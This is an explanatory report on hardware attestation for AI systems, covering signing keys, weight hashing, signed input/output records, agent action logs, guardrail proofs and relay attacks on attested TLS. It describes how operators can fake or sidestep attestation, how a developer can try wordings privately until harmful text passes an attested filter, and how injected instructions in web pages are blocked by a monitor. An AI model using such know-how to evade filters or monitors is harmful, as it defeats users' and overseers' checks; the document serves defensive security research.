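Debug mode lets the host inspect an enclave's memory. The company could launch the audited Medsign in this mode, and the measurement would still be correct because it does not cover the debug setting. The company could then copy *sk* out of memory and sign any reading it liked.

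If the hospital ignores the measurement, the company can run a different program on a genuine, fully patched machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Their system runs a guardrail, a filter on an AI agent's inputs and outputs, in an AWS Nitro enclave and lets users confirm that it ran. In ten trials, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code, and the verifier detected the wrong measurement every time. It also caught all 100 attempts to alter a byte of the evidence and all 100 attempts to alter a response. Any sound hash and signature scheme should achieve this, so the trials mainly show that the programmers connected the parts correctly.

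A matching measurement does little good if the program later loads unmeasured code or data. The WhatsApp service read environment variables, a kind of configuration setting, after the hardware had taken its measurement. Trail of Bits pointed out that an insider could set one called LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load extra code into a program as it starts. The insider's code would then run inside the enclave, and the evidence would still look valid. The hypervisor could also supply false hardware tables describing devices with access to the VM's memory, and use them to extract encryption keys. Meta now restricts the variables and checks the tables during boot.

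Skipping the report data check breaks the link between the evidence and the key. The company can take authentic evidence from an honest Medsign enclave, attach a public key of its own, and sign whatever it wants with the matching private key. Checks 1 to 5 pass because the evidence is real. Check 7 passes because the signature matches the public key the hospital received.

A verifier might check the key in R but leave out the challenge. Trail of Bits found this flaw in the WhatsApp service, where an attacker who broke into one enclave once could save its evidence and keys and impersonate it indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random value from each client. A challenge protects a long-lived signing key less than it seems to, because a company that has stolen *sk* and still runs the original enclave can pass each new challenge to that enclave and receive fresh evidence for the same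 *pk*. The challenge limits the damage only if the enclave also replaces its key.

Finally, a hospital that doesn't check the message signature can't verify the reading, even with excellent evidence about the enclave. Anyone between Medsign and the hospital can change "no fracture" to "fracture".

### Why the verifier has to know the program

If Medsign has an undocumented command that prints *sk*, the company can sign readings outside any enclave. All seven checks still pass, and everything in the evidence is still true.

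*Cerisier* (2026), a formal logic for proving things about programs that use attestation, includes a small example of the same reasoning. An enclave runs a program that signs only the number 42. A client confirms that the enclave's identity is the hash of that program, checks the signature, and can then rely on the signed value being 42. The proof depends on the program's text. If the program instead signed any number the host supplied, both checks would still pass, but the client could conclude nothing about the number.

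Medsign must therefore keep *sk* secret and sign only readings that it has obtained from the model itself. If it signed whatever the host sent, it would offer little more than an HSM does, even if it guarded *sk* perfectly.

An auditor reading Medsign's source would look for an export or backup command, a remote login, and logs or crash reports that might contain the key. The auditor would also check the random number generator, because a host that can predict its output can work out *sk*. Medsign must also generate the key itself, because an imported key could have copies elsewhere.

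Code that loads after launch needs particular care. In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer's private agent loads after the measurement so that its design can stay secret. If the agent can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it can bypass the guardrail, and it could read a signing key the same way. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts, which are text and not executable code. Asad and colleagues also note that an attacker could exploit the VM before it requests evidence and make it commit to a key that the attacker holds. The evidence would then pass every check, including the one on report data.

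### From a measurement to readable source

The laboratory audited source code, but the hospital receives a 48-byte hash. To connect the hash to the audited code, somebody has to build the program from the source and predict the measurement the hardware will produce.

On AMD machines, the secure processor builds up the measurement one memory page at a time:

Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

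The last value of D is M. Each step includes the previous one, so loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses changes M. To predict M, the laboratory needs the exact boot firmware, kernel, initial file system, kernel command line and number of virtual processors. The public tool sev-snp-measure does the calculation.

The build also has to be reproducible: anyone who compiles the same source must get the same file, byte for byte. Ordinary builds often are not. Asad and colleagues list common causes: a compiler that does not always give the same output, a library whose version the developer has not fixed, and a timestamp embedded in the finished file. Any of these changes M, and the laboratory then cannot tell a harmless timestamp from a hidden export command without taking the program apart. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on reproducible images but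 that full reproducibility remained difficult.

The measured code has to contain the expected hashes of any software that loads after launch. In Meta's service, the initial file system contains a hash of the main file system and checks it before continuing. The main file system contains an agent that checks each application package and adds the result to the evidence. A researcher can follow this chain from M to the application if every link is available to inspect.

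Software changes often, and the hospital needs each new measurement. If it asks the company directly, the company can send that one hospital the measurement of a doctored program while sending everyone else the measurement of the genuine one. To address this, the company must enter every measurement in a public log that nobody is supposed to edit, and the client rejects any program whose measurement isn't in it. The company can still log a bad program, but doing so leaves a permanent record that researchers may find.

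Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs Meta's log and signs and timestamps each entry. WhatsApp's client has Cloudflare's public key built in and will not connect without valid log entries. Meta also logs a list of withdrawn software, which it publishes every three hours with signatures valid for 24 hours. The log lacks the cryptographic structure that would let outsiders prove that no one has removed an old entry, so they must trust Cloudflare on this.

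Meta promises to give eligible researchers its binaries (compiled programs) but keeps its models and system prompts private. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that assessed the same service, wrote that fully verifiable transparency would require every file and binary to be open-source and covered by attestation. Partial transparency may be enough for a signing program. An AI company can publish the small amount of code that handles *sk* and keep its model weights secret, as long as the published code cannot be made to run hidden code.

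AMD also offers a way to avoid tracking measurements. The owner of a VM signs the expected measurement in advance, and the secure processor does not complete the launch if the actual one differs. The evidence then includes a hash of the owner's key, and a verifier can accept any program approved with that key. But if the AI company holds the key, the hospital again has to trust the company about what the program does, so it makes more sense for the testing laboratory to hold it.

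### Other ways to connect evidence and messages

The protocol above uses hardware evidence once and then signs many messages with *sk*. Signing is fast, and recipients who have accepted *pk* need only an ordinary signature check. But the evidence can go out of date. If someone breaks the firmware in March, evidence from February still describes a fully patched machine, and an attacker who extracts *sk* can sign on any computer. The VM system in *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* carries this risk because, after one successful check, its key broker registers the public key and accepts all later reports signed with the private one.

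An enclave can do without a workload signing key by requesting new evidence for every message. Jin and colleagues do this, putting a hash of the user's input and the agent's response where the public key's hash would otherwise go. The attestation key's signature then covers the message directly. There is no workload key to steal, and each message comes with the machine's current TCB version. But every recipient has to check the full evidence, and the platform has to produce it each time. On Intel TDX, each request also passes through a quoting service on the host, so the operator can delay or block individual signatures.

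Batching reduces the number of hardware requests. A Merkle tree hashes items in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Duddu and He give an example with four parties, A to D, each of whom has asked a model to do something. The enclave hashes each party's request and output into a leaf L and computes:

root = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))

One piece of hardware evidence covers the root. To check its result, C needs only L_D and H(L_A, L_B). It recomputes L_C from its request and output, hashes L_C with L_D, hashes that value with H(L_A, L_B), and compares the final hash with the root in the evidence. The enclave adds random data to each leaf because, without it, C could guess D's result if it were short and confirm the guess by hashing.

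The amount of data each recipient needs grows slowly with the size of the batch. In a batch of about a million messages, each recipient needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. The enclave has to wait for the batch to fill before it can request evidence, so batching suits nightly test results better than a live conversation. If recipients want to use their own challenges, the enclave can include each challenge in that recipient's leaf.

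A certificate authority can also check the evidence for everyone and issue a certificate for *pk* containing the measurement. Recipients can then use certificate software they already have. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* (Trzupek) presents a working example from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. A confidential VM generated a quote and entered it in Rekor, a public log. DigiCert then issued a 90-day certificate with a measurement in the field that usually holds a website's name.

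This option is the easiest for recipients but requires the most trust. They rely on DigiCert having checked the evidence properly, and the certificate could remain valid for up to three months after the machine stops being secure. DigiCert's example certificate shows a TDX register called RTMR0, which normally covers the virtual machine's firmware settings, but a hospital that wanted to identify Medsign would also need the measurements of the software loaded afterwards. A suspicious recipient can use the log entry to look up the original quote.

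### What it costs

Duddu and He compared producing hardware evidence for every statement with signing statements using an attested key inside the enclave. They used an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 and three open-weight language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the added time as a share of the computation time.

| Application | Hardware evidence each time | Attested in-enclave key |
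|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a private document | 0.07–0.13% | 0.003–0.005% |
| Finding categories common to several private sets | 0.05–0.18% | 0.003–0.014% |
| Answering questions from a private database | 0.02–0.03% | about 0.001% |

In the document application, using the key reduced the overhead of attestation by a factor of about 24. The measurements include hashing the inputs and outputs but not the model's weights, which took about a minute to hash at start-up.

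The percentages are tiny partly because the computations are slow. Answering a question about a document and checking the answer for leaks took 10.5 to 11.8 seconds, and 0.1 per cent of ten seconds is ten milliseconds. The direct timings for the private sets agree with this. Hardware evidence added 9.2 to 10.9 milliseconds per party with two parties, and 6.1 to 6.6 milliseconds with six because they shared a batch. Using the in-enclave key added 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds. For a model that classifies an image in a tenth of a second, ten milliseconds would be a 10 per cent overhead. The hardware figures include only a new TDX quote for each statement, so new GPU evidence would add to them.

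On AWS Nitro, Jin and colleagues' system took about 98 milliseconds to generate evidence for each response and 5 milliseconds to verify it. Running the agent and guardrail inside the enclave added much more delay, making them 25 to 38 per cent slower, mainly because of encryption and extra network steps. Duddu and He's baseline already ran inside a TEE, so their percentages exclude any slowdown from the TEE itself.

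Speed is therefore a weak reason to give a chatbot a long-lived signing key. If an answer takes several seconds, the service has time to get new hardware evidence for each one, and there is no workload key to steal. The attested key is more useful for fast models, very busy servers, and recipients who can check an ordinary signature but not a chip vendor's evidence.

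## Tying a signature to particular weights, inputs and outputs

An attested key identifies a program, but an answer also depends on the model the program runs. Medsign's measurement covers the code that handles X-rays but not the model files, which Medsign loads after launch. The company could therefore supply a cheaper or untested model without changing the measurement. To prevent this, Medsign has to identify the files it loaded and include that identity in every statement it signs.

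### Signing the model files

A released model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers the model can process. It sometimes also contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour. Changing any of these can change the model's outputs.

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format therefore covers the whole folder. OpenSSF says the format lists every file with its cryptographic hash, leaves room for notes, and adds one digital signature over the complete list, called the manifest. The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter or repackage the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software. An envelope combines the manifest with its signature, and a "Sigstore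 bundle" wraps the envelope. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the signing tool, the bundle also contains the material needed to check the signature. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or a key in a hardware device, or they can use Sigstore, a service that removes the need to manage a long-lived key.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. One of them is a 131-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this exact set of files, but it provides no assurance from Meta.

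OpenSSF recommends signing models during training and checking the signature whenever somebody uploads a model, deploys it or builds on it. On an ordinary server, this check protects an honest deployer from a tampered download, but a dishonest deployer can run the check and then load a different model.

### Checking the files inside an enclave

An enclave can make the check binding, because the code that performs it is part of the measurement:

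1. The measured code contains the publisher's public key, so the host cannot substitute its own.
2. The enclave reads the manifest from the host's disk and checks the signature.
3. It copies each model file into protected memory, hashes the copy, and compares the result with the manifest. It stops if a file is missing, altered or unlisted.
4. It loads the model from the copies it has just checked.
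5. It keeps the hash of the manifest, *w*, as the model's identifier.

If the enclave hashed a file on disk and then read it again to load it, the host could swap the file in between. Files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can also run code as soon as a program loads them, so the enclave has to finish checking a file before interpreting it.

A developer could instead write *w* into the measured code. The measurement would identify the model as well as the program, but every new model would need a new measurement. With the publisher's key in the code, the same program can load any model that the publisher has signed, including an old one with known faults, so the verifier has to see *w* in each signed statement.

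### From published weights to a signed answer

In the earlier example Medsign signed only the text of its reading, which leaves open which scan it had read and with which model. A fuller statement is:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, Hash(weights, system prompt, input, output))

The system prompt is the standing instruction that the company gives the model before the user's input. In practice the program would hash the items separately and then hash the results together:

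*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(label ‖ *r* ‖ *w* ‖ H(*p*) ‖ H(*x*) ‖ H(*y*)))

Here *p* is the system prompt, *x* the input, *y* the output and *r* a random value that the user sends with the request. Each inner hash has a fixed length, so nobody can move words from the end of the system prompt to the start of the input and get the same result. Separate hashes also let the company keep the system prompt private and send only H(*p*). This hash should ideally include random data, as in the Merkle tree's leaves.

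Suppose a university has published the X-ray model that the company uses. One answer then travels as follows:

1. The university hashes its files, signs the manifest and publishes everything. The value of *w* is 41c7…e05a.
2. The laboratory downloads the files, checks the signature and tests the model in Medsign with a particular system prompt. It publishes *w* and H(*p*) next to Medsign's measurement.
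3. The company starts Medsign, which checks the files and computes *w*.
4. The hospital accepts Medsign's public key after checking the evidence, then sends scan 4471 and a fresh *r*.
5. Medsign gives the system prompt and the scan to the model, which returns "Scan 4471: no fracture".
6. Medsign signs the statement and sends the reading, *w*, H(*p*) and *s*.
7. The hospital compares *w* and H(*p*) with the laboratory's values. It hashes its own copies of the scan and the reading, rebuilds the signed hash from all the parts, and checks *s*.

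If the hospital skips the comparison in step 7, a valid signature shows only that some model signed by the university produced the reading.

The company can still influence the reading in one way even when every check passes. Many models generate text partly at random, so the company could submit the same scan ten times, get ten genuine signatures, and forward the reading it prefers. Medsign could prevent this by answering each *r* only once, but it would need a record of used values that the host cannot erase.

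Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that if a model samples its output randomly, a third party cannot re-run it on the recorded input and expect the same output. For the outputs to match, the program would have to record its sampling settings and the state of its random number generator. Even then, parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the auditor would also need the same numerical software and hardware set-up. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely on the enclave's attestation that *y* came from *x*.

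### From small classifiers to language models

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) introduced the signed link between model, input and output in *LAMINATOR*. They began with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training data, accuracy and limits. Readers normally have to trust the developer's claims. LAMINATOR runs the computations behind those claims in Intel SGX enclaves, where a short script hashes the inputs and outputs and the hardware signs the result.

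Laminator uses a separate enclave for each kind of claim. One trains a model and links the model's hash to the hashes of the dataset and settings. Another links the model's hash to its accuracy on a test set, and a third signs individual predictions. Because the same model hash appears in all three statements, a verifier can combine them and conclude, for example, that a prediction came from a model that was trained on a named dataset and scored 81 per cent on a named test. To guard against files being swapped between hashing and use, Laminator also replaces Python's file-opening function with one that reads and hashes a file in a single pass.

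The tests used six small models of about 12,000 to 15 million parameters. Attestation added at most 0.32 per cent to training time and 0.35 per cent to the time for an accuracy test. It added 39 to 3,955 per cent to the time for a single prediction, because the hardware evidence took about 29 milliseconds and the smallest model needed less than one millisecond to make a prediction.

An attested key again avoids most of the overhead of hardware evidence, but for the largest image model it reduced the added time only from 127 to 102 milliseconds. Almost all of the remaining added time came from rehashing the model's file for every prediction, which a service can avoid by hashing the file once when it loads the model.

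*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to AI safety benchmarks. The audit runs inside a TEE, which hides the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the developer. The questions would lose their value if the developer could train on them. Users can afterwards verify that the model they are talking to is one that complied. This verification depends on the weights hash, since without it a developer could have one model audited and serve another. *Cove*, a paper on audits among several parties who distrust one another, objects that existing schemes each use a custom protocol, so every new arrangement has to establish its chain of trust from scratch.

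*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Laminator's method to large language models, using an Intel TDX virtual machine and an Nvidia H100. For a single answer, the evidence contains hashes of the question, the model, the tokenizer and the response, along with evidence from the GPU. For a chat, it also includes a hash of the conversation so far, because a reply such as "yes, double it" can't be understood without the earlier messages. The system prompt isn't hashed separately, so the evidence covers it only if the program includes it in the question or the history.

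PAL\*M also has to identify datasets too large for protected memory. Training programs typically leave these on disk and read records in random order, while an ordinary hash depends on order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record *d* together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results:

h(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × h(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*

where *q* is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, and including the position reveals whether the host returned record 7 when the program asked for record 3. Each record costs about 2.5 milliseconds. That made up a small part of the work of training GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, where attestation took 5.6 per cent of the total time. For calculating simple statistics about a dataset it took 42.5 per cent.

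The table shows how long it took to answer questions with and without attestation, and how much of the time went on hashing.

| Model | One question | With attestation | 50-question chat | With attestation | Hashing, one question / chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 27.2 / 28.3 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s | 40.6 s | 471.2 s | 489.7 s | 16.3 / 17.5 s |
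| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s | 29.9 s | 232.7 s | 249.4 s | 14.6 / 15.7 s |

Attestation tripled Llama's running time for a single question. For the chat, Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of 11.4 per cent of the total time including attestation, which is a 12.8 per cent increase over the time without it. Hashing took almost as long for one question as for fifty, because nearly all of that time went on the 15 gigabytes of weights. A service that loads its model once and runs for weeks would spread those 27 seconds of hashing over all its answers. Hashing NVIDIA's 131-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1 at the same speed would take about four minutes.

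Companies often run a compressed ("quantized") copy of a model to save memory, and its hash does not match the published one. PAL\*M can attest the compression step, linking the old hash to the new one, so a verifier can trace an answer through the compressed model to the published weights. Compressing Llama-3.1-8B this way took 813 seconds instead of 774. But the laboratory's test results are for the uncompressed model, and the link between the hashes does not show that the compressed copy is equally accurate.

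### Weights that change after measurement

Hashing the weights only once, at load, saves computation but assumes that they stay the same afterwards. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. Widely used machine-learning libraries have had flaws that an attacker could exploit at runtime. An attacker who did so inside the enclave could corrupt or replace the weights after the program had hashed them, or redirect a request to a smaller model in the same virtual machine, and later statements would still contain the original *w*.

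EVOLVE monitors the program as it runs. A modified compiler sends nearly every memory write, and every call whose destination is computed at run time, through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. When a request arrives, the monitor authorises the code of one model. It then records in four flags whether the operation began, whether it finished, whether all memory writes followed the rules, and whether all calls did. The hardware evidence covers the input, the output, the flags and the verifier's challenge. If another model's code writes to the output, the memory flag changes from 1 to 0, and a verifier should reject the result.

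On small models running on a CPU, each monitored write took about half a microsecond. An average request took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73. The largest increase was under two milliseconds.

EVOLVE deals well with misdirected requests and overwritten outputs, but its protection against altered weights is less clear. Its rules for memory writes protect the input, output, monitor and flags but don't list the weights, and the monitor allows any unlisted write. An attacker who found a way to overwrite the requested model's weights could therefore leave all four flags at 1, unless another protection, such as read-only memory, stopped the write. Adding the weights to the protected list looks like a natural extension for a model in the CPU's memory.

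Checking that the weights have not changed is harder for large models, because their weights sit in GPU memory and EVOLVE's monitor cannot track what the GPU writes. Nvidia's drivers also need an operating system kernel, which the current design does not support. A service could rehash the weights at intervals, which takes about half a minute for an 8-billion-parameter model. This would detect a lasting change, but an attacker could alter the weights for one answer and restore them before the next check.

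### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email program or a web search, so a hash of its first input and last output leaves out most of what happened. One remedy is an action evidence package, which Sokolov defines as a signed, append-only record of what the agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. If the agent's own software writes and signs this record, the operator can replace the model or switch off a safety filter and still produce a well-formed package.

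Sokolov therefore puts a hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh challenge into hardware evidence that also contains a measurement of the model. He tested the idea with an emulated TPM:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected model, fresh challenge | Attested |
| Different model measurement | Contested |
| Old evidence, new challenge | Expired |
| Forged outcome with genuine evidence | Rejected |

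These results show that the protocol works as designed. They are weak evidence about real machines, because the tests used a software TPM and a made-up value for the "model measurement", whereas a deployment would hash a model file. The separate categories are still useful to an investigator. For example, a record might show a properly authorised action with "contested" hardware evidence, which suggests that the operator ran something other than the declared model.

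KNOX, the system for supervised testing of agents, controls actions as well as recording them. Duddu and colleagues divide the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it expects before the agent reads any web pages or emails that might contain hostile instructions. A monitor inside the enclave compares each call the executor proposes with the next one on the list and blocks any that differ. It also checks the applicable regulations and any stop conditions, such as a time limit.

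Every action and verdict becomes an entry in a hash chain:

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i*. Anyone who removes, alters or reorders an entry changes the final value, which the enclave signs with its attested key. A verifier recomputes the chain and confirms that each model involved has the expected weights hash.

Some checks provide stronger evidence than others. Comparing a tool call with the list is an exact test, but deciding whether sending a patient's results to an insurer complies with privacy law requires judgement, which KNOX leaves to another language model. A verifier can confirm which model judged the action and what it decided, but needs accuracy tests to know how often that model is right. KNOX also limits the requests the executor can make to the operating system. Its evidence includes the intended limits but doesn't directly show that the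 system applied them.

### When the attested code is weak

The guardrail system of Jin and colleagues shows how much can remain unproved even when attestation works perfectly. The attestation proves that a particular filter ran before an agent's response went out. Jin and colleagues also measured how good the filters were.

If a service filters messages with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies them as safe or unsafe, a user could receive sound evidence that the filter ran on a message it wrongly passed. In a set of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of the unsafe messages, and 59 per cent of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Loki, a fact-checking tool, caught 81 per cent of false answers but also rejected 39 per cent of true ones.

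A dishonest developer doesn't have to rely on chance to get harmful text past the filter. Users need the filter's source code to confirm its measurement, so the developer has it too and can try different wordings in private until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers this way while presenting valid proof. They suggest that users insist on filters that the research community has tested and endorsed. This would help with weak filters but would not stop a developer from searching for gaps in a strong one.

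The prototype also sent its model calls, including those to Llama Guard 3, to outside services, so its evidence showed which service the program had called but not which weights had answered. In the version built into a Telegram chatbot, the signed data included the response but not the user's question. In the published demonstration, somebody asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the reply begins with "No". Because only the reply was signed, the developer could later present it as the answer to a different question.

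### The ladder of conclusions

A verifier can draw four conclusions from an attested answer, each of which depends on the ones above it in the table.

| Conclusion | What the hospital checks | What it still has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| An enclave on a genuine chip holds the key | The evidence and the public key in its report data | Nobody has stolen the attestation key or copied *sk* |
| The enclave runs this program | The measurement, against the laboratory's value | The audit found every way to export or misuse *sk* |
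| The program loaded these weights | *w*, against the laboratory's test report | Nothing altered the weights after the program hashed them |
| The model produced this output from this input | The hashes of the scan, the system prompt and the reading | The program gave the model exactly these inputs and signed exactly what came back |

Many deployments will attest the program but not the model. Sokolov notes that including the model in the attested state takes deliberate engineering, which not every operator has done. A service that attests only its program supports only the first two conclusions, even if its operator advertises a particular model.

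The fourth conclusion does not make the answer true, because Medsign can run the tested model faithfully on scan 4471 and sign "no fracture" when the wrist is broken. Bicakci (2026) makes the same distinction in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. In his design, each score comes with a signed record of the model, the scoring rules and the output. The record also contains two hashes of the proposal, one of the file the applicant submitted and one of the cleaned-up text that the model read. An applicant who appeals can find out whether the agency used the declared model and rules on the right document, but needs bias studies and human reviewers to assess whether the score was fair.

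Attestation does not make the model safe either. An attested safety test shows how particular weights scored on particular questions under particular instructions. If the company changes the system prompt, H(*p*) will differ from the laboratory's value, and the hospital can discount the test. If a user asks about something the test didn't cover, all the hashes will still match, but the score won't indicate whether the answer is safe.

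The hash of a finished model contains no information about how the model was trained. Laminator and PAL\*M can link a model to its dataset, but only if the training took place inside their enclaves, so a developer cannot add that evidence to an existing model afterwards. Attested fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B identifies the fine-tuning data but not Meta's original training data. The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch was GPT-2, on a single GPU, and they leave training across many machines to future work. A dataset hash also doesn't establish where the data came from, so someone still has to certify its claimed origin, or that it contains no private records.

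### Comparison with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can support the last two conclusions in the table without the first two. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and sends each answer with a mathematical proof that those weights produce that answer from the given input. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the weights. It also does not need to know which program or machine did the calculation, because a wrong result would have no valid proof.

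The verifier therefore has to trust only the mathematical assumptions behind the proof system and the software that implements it, not a chip vendor, firmware or the security of a building. A stolen attestation key or access to the company's server does not help anyone forge such a proof.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Duddu and colleagues cite a system that needed 72 seconds, including the proof, to train a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, for one pass through about 262,000 records. Chantasantitam and colleagues put the computation for such proofs at 518 to 4,200 times that of the training itself. They cite about 15 minutes for a single training step of VGG11, an image classifier with about nine million parameters in Laminator's version. Laminator added 1.2 seconds to an entire VGG11 training run of more than five hours. The experiments used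 different data and machines, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. Bicakci considers the proofs computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

Attestation can also handle more kinds of work than zero-knowledge proofs. Laminator can attest any property that a developer can calculate in Python, whereas a zero-knowledge system needs the calculation in a form its mathematics can process, and common neural network operations are hard to put into that form. The two methods also differ in privacy. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the hospital, but the company that produces the proof normally sees the scan. An enclave can also hide the scan from the company.

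Zero-knowledge proofs would be most valuable where the party under suspicion owns the server, but they still require too much computation to be practical for large models. They are more promising for small calculations. Laminator's design lets a verifier combine hardware evidence with such proofs, so a developer could run a large model in an enclave and use a zero-knowledge proof for a simple final step, such as adding up a benchmark score from the signed answers.

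## Relay attacks on genuine evidence

Evidence shows that an enclave somewhere is running the expected program, but not, by itself, that the client is connected to that enclave. A dishonest server can pass the client's challenge to an honest enclave, collect genuine evidence and present it as its own. This relay attack requires neither a forged signature nor a stolen attestation key.

### The message flow

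Suppose the hospital wants to keep its scans private and asks for evidence before sending the first one. Medsign puts only the challenge *c* in the report data field. The company wants to keep copies of the scans, so it places an ordinary server, the relay, in front of Medsign.

| Step | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | Relay | Opens an encrypted connection and sends *c* |
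| 2 | Relay | Medsign | Opens a second encrypted connection and sends the same *c* |
| 3 | Medsign | Relay | Genuine evidence containing *c* |
| 4 | Relay | Hospital | The same evidence |
| 5 | Hospital | Relay | Scan 4471, encrypted with a key that the relay also holds |

The certificate chain, TCB version, debug flag, measurement and challenge are all correct, so the hospital accepts the evidence and the relay reads the scan. The hospital has no sign that there are two connections instead of one.

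### Attested TLS

Encrypted connections usually use TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In its opening exchange, the handshake, the client sends a random number and a value gˣ, and the server replies with gʸ. Each side can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper cannot. The server sends a certificate containing its public key and signs the messages so far with the matching private key. Both sides then derive the keys for the rest of the connection from gˣʸ and the handshake messages.

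Attested TLS adds evidence to this exchange. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) sorts the designs by when the server produces the evidence.

A server can produce attestation evidence before the TLS handshake, for example to obtain a certificate from an authority that checks the evidence. This requires no change to TLS, but somebody has to run the authority, and an attacker may be able to replay old evidence.

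When evidence is produced during the handshake, the server usually sends it with its certificate. The client can then check the enclave before sending any data, but this design requires changes to TLS.

In the third design, the two sides first finish an ordinary handshake. The client then sends a challenge, and the enclave returns evidence that covers a value derived from the connection's keys (TLS calls this value an exporter). A relay has one connection to the hospital and another to Medsign, with different keys, so Medsign's evidence doesn't match the hospital's connection. The client has to hold back its data until the evidence arrives, and the application has to manage the extra exchange. The client can also ask for new evidence later without reconnecting.

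Many designs that attest during the handshake rely on the server's TLS key instead of an exporter. They put a hash of the TLS public key and the challenge in the report data field. The relay must present Medsign's public key and sign the handshake with the private key, which is inside the enclave. It could forward the handshake unchanged, but then it would never learn gˣʸ and would see only encrypted data. But if the TLS private key leaks, the relay can carry out its own key exchange with the hospital, sign it with the stolen key and attach Medsign's evidence.

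### What the formal analysis found

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and two co-authors tested how well different contents of the report data field prevent relays. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif, a tool that treats the cryptography as an abstract set of rules and searches for ways in which an attacker could combine messages to break a stated property. The property here was:

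Client(*e*, *a*) and Server(*e*, *b*) ⇒ *a* = *b*

When a client accepts evidence that an enclave produced, the client's connection and the enclave's must have the same secret. The researchers tested this for three secrets. Level 1 uses gˣʸ. Level 2 uses the client's handshake key, which depends on gˣʸ and both sides' complete opening messages. Level 3 uses the key that encrypts the client's application data, such as the hospital's scan. A protocol that reaches a higher level also reaches the lower ones.

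The attacker controls the network and may also hold the TLS private key of a genuine enclave. The results below come from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF. The "early exporter" is a value computed from the client's opening message.

| Contents of the report data field | Where used | Highest level reached |
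|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing, earlier specification | None |
| Challenge | – | None |
| Early exporter | – | 1 |
| Server's TLS public key | – | None |
| Challenge and early exporter | – | 1 |
| Challenge and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification | None |
| Challenge, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft | 1 |
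| The researchers' proposed fix | – | 2 |

All seven existing methods remained open to relay attacks. An earlier message, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), had reported that none of them reached even level 1, so the September results are slightly better for the methods that use an exporter.

The proposed fix ties the evidence to the server's handshake signature, but it does not reach level 3. Evidence sent during the handshake may never reach it, because the key for application data depends on all the handshake messages up to the server's last one, including the message that carries the evidence. The evidence would therefore have to contain a value computed partly from itself. Sardar and his co-authors say only that level 3 "may not" be possible this way without additional assumptions. They believe that attestation after the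 handshake can reach it.

The models cover connections in which only the server proves its identity, and they exclude handshakes that start from a secret the two sides already share.

### How much depends on a stolen key

The table does not show how much the attacks differ in difficulty. The attack is easy if the report data field contains only a random number from the client, because the relay needs no stolen key. If the field also contains the hash of the TLS public key, the relay needs the private key from inside the enclave.

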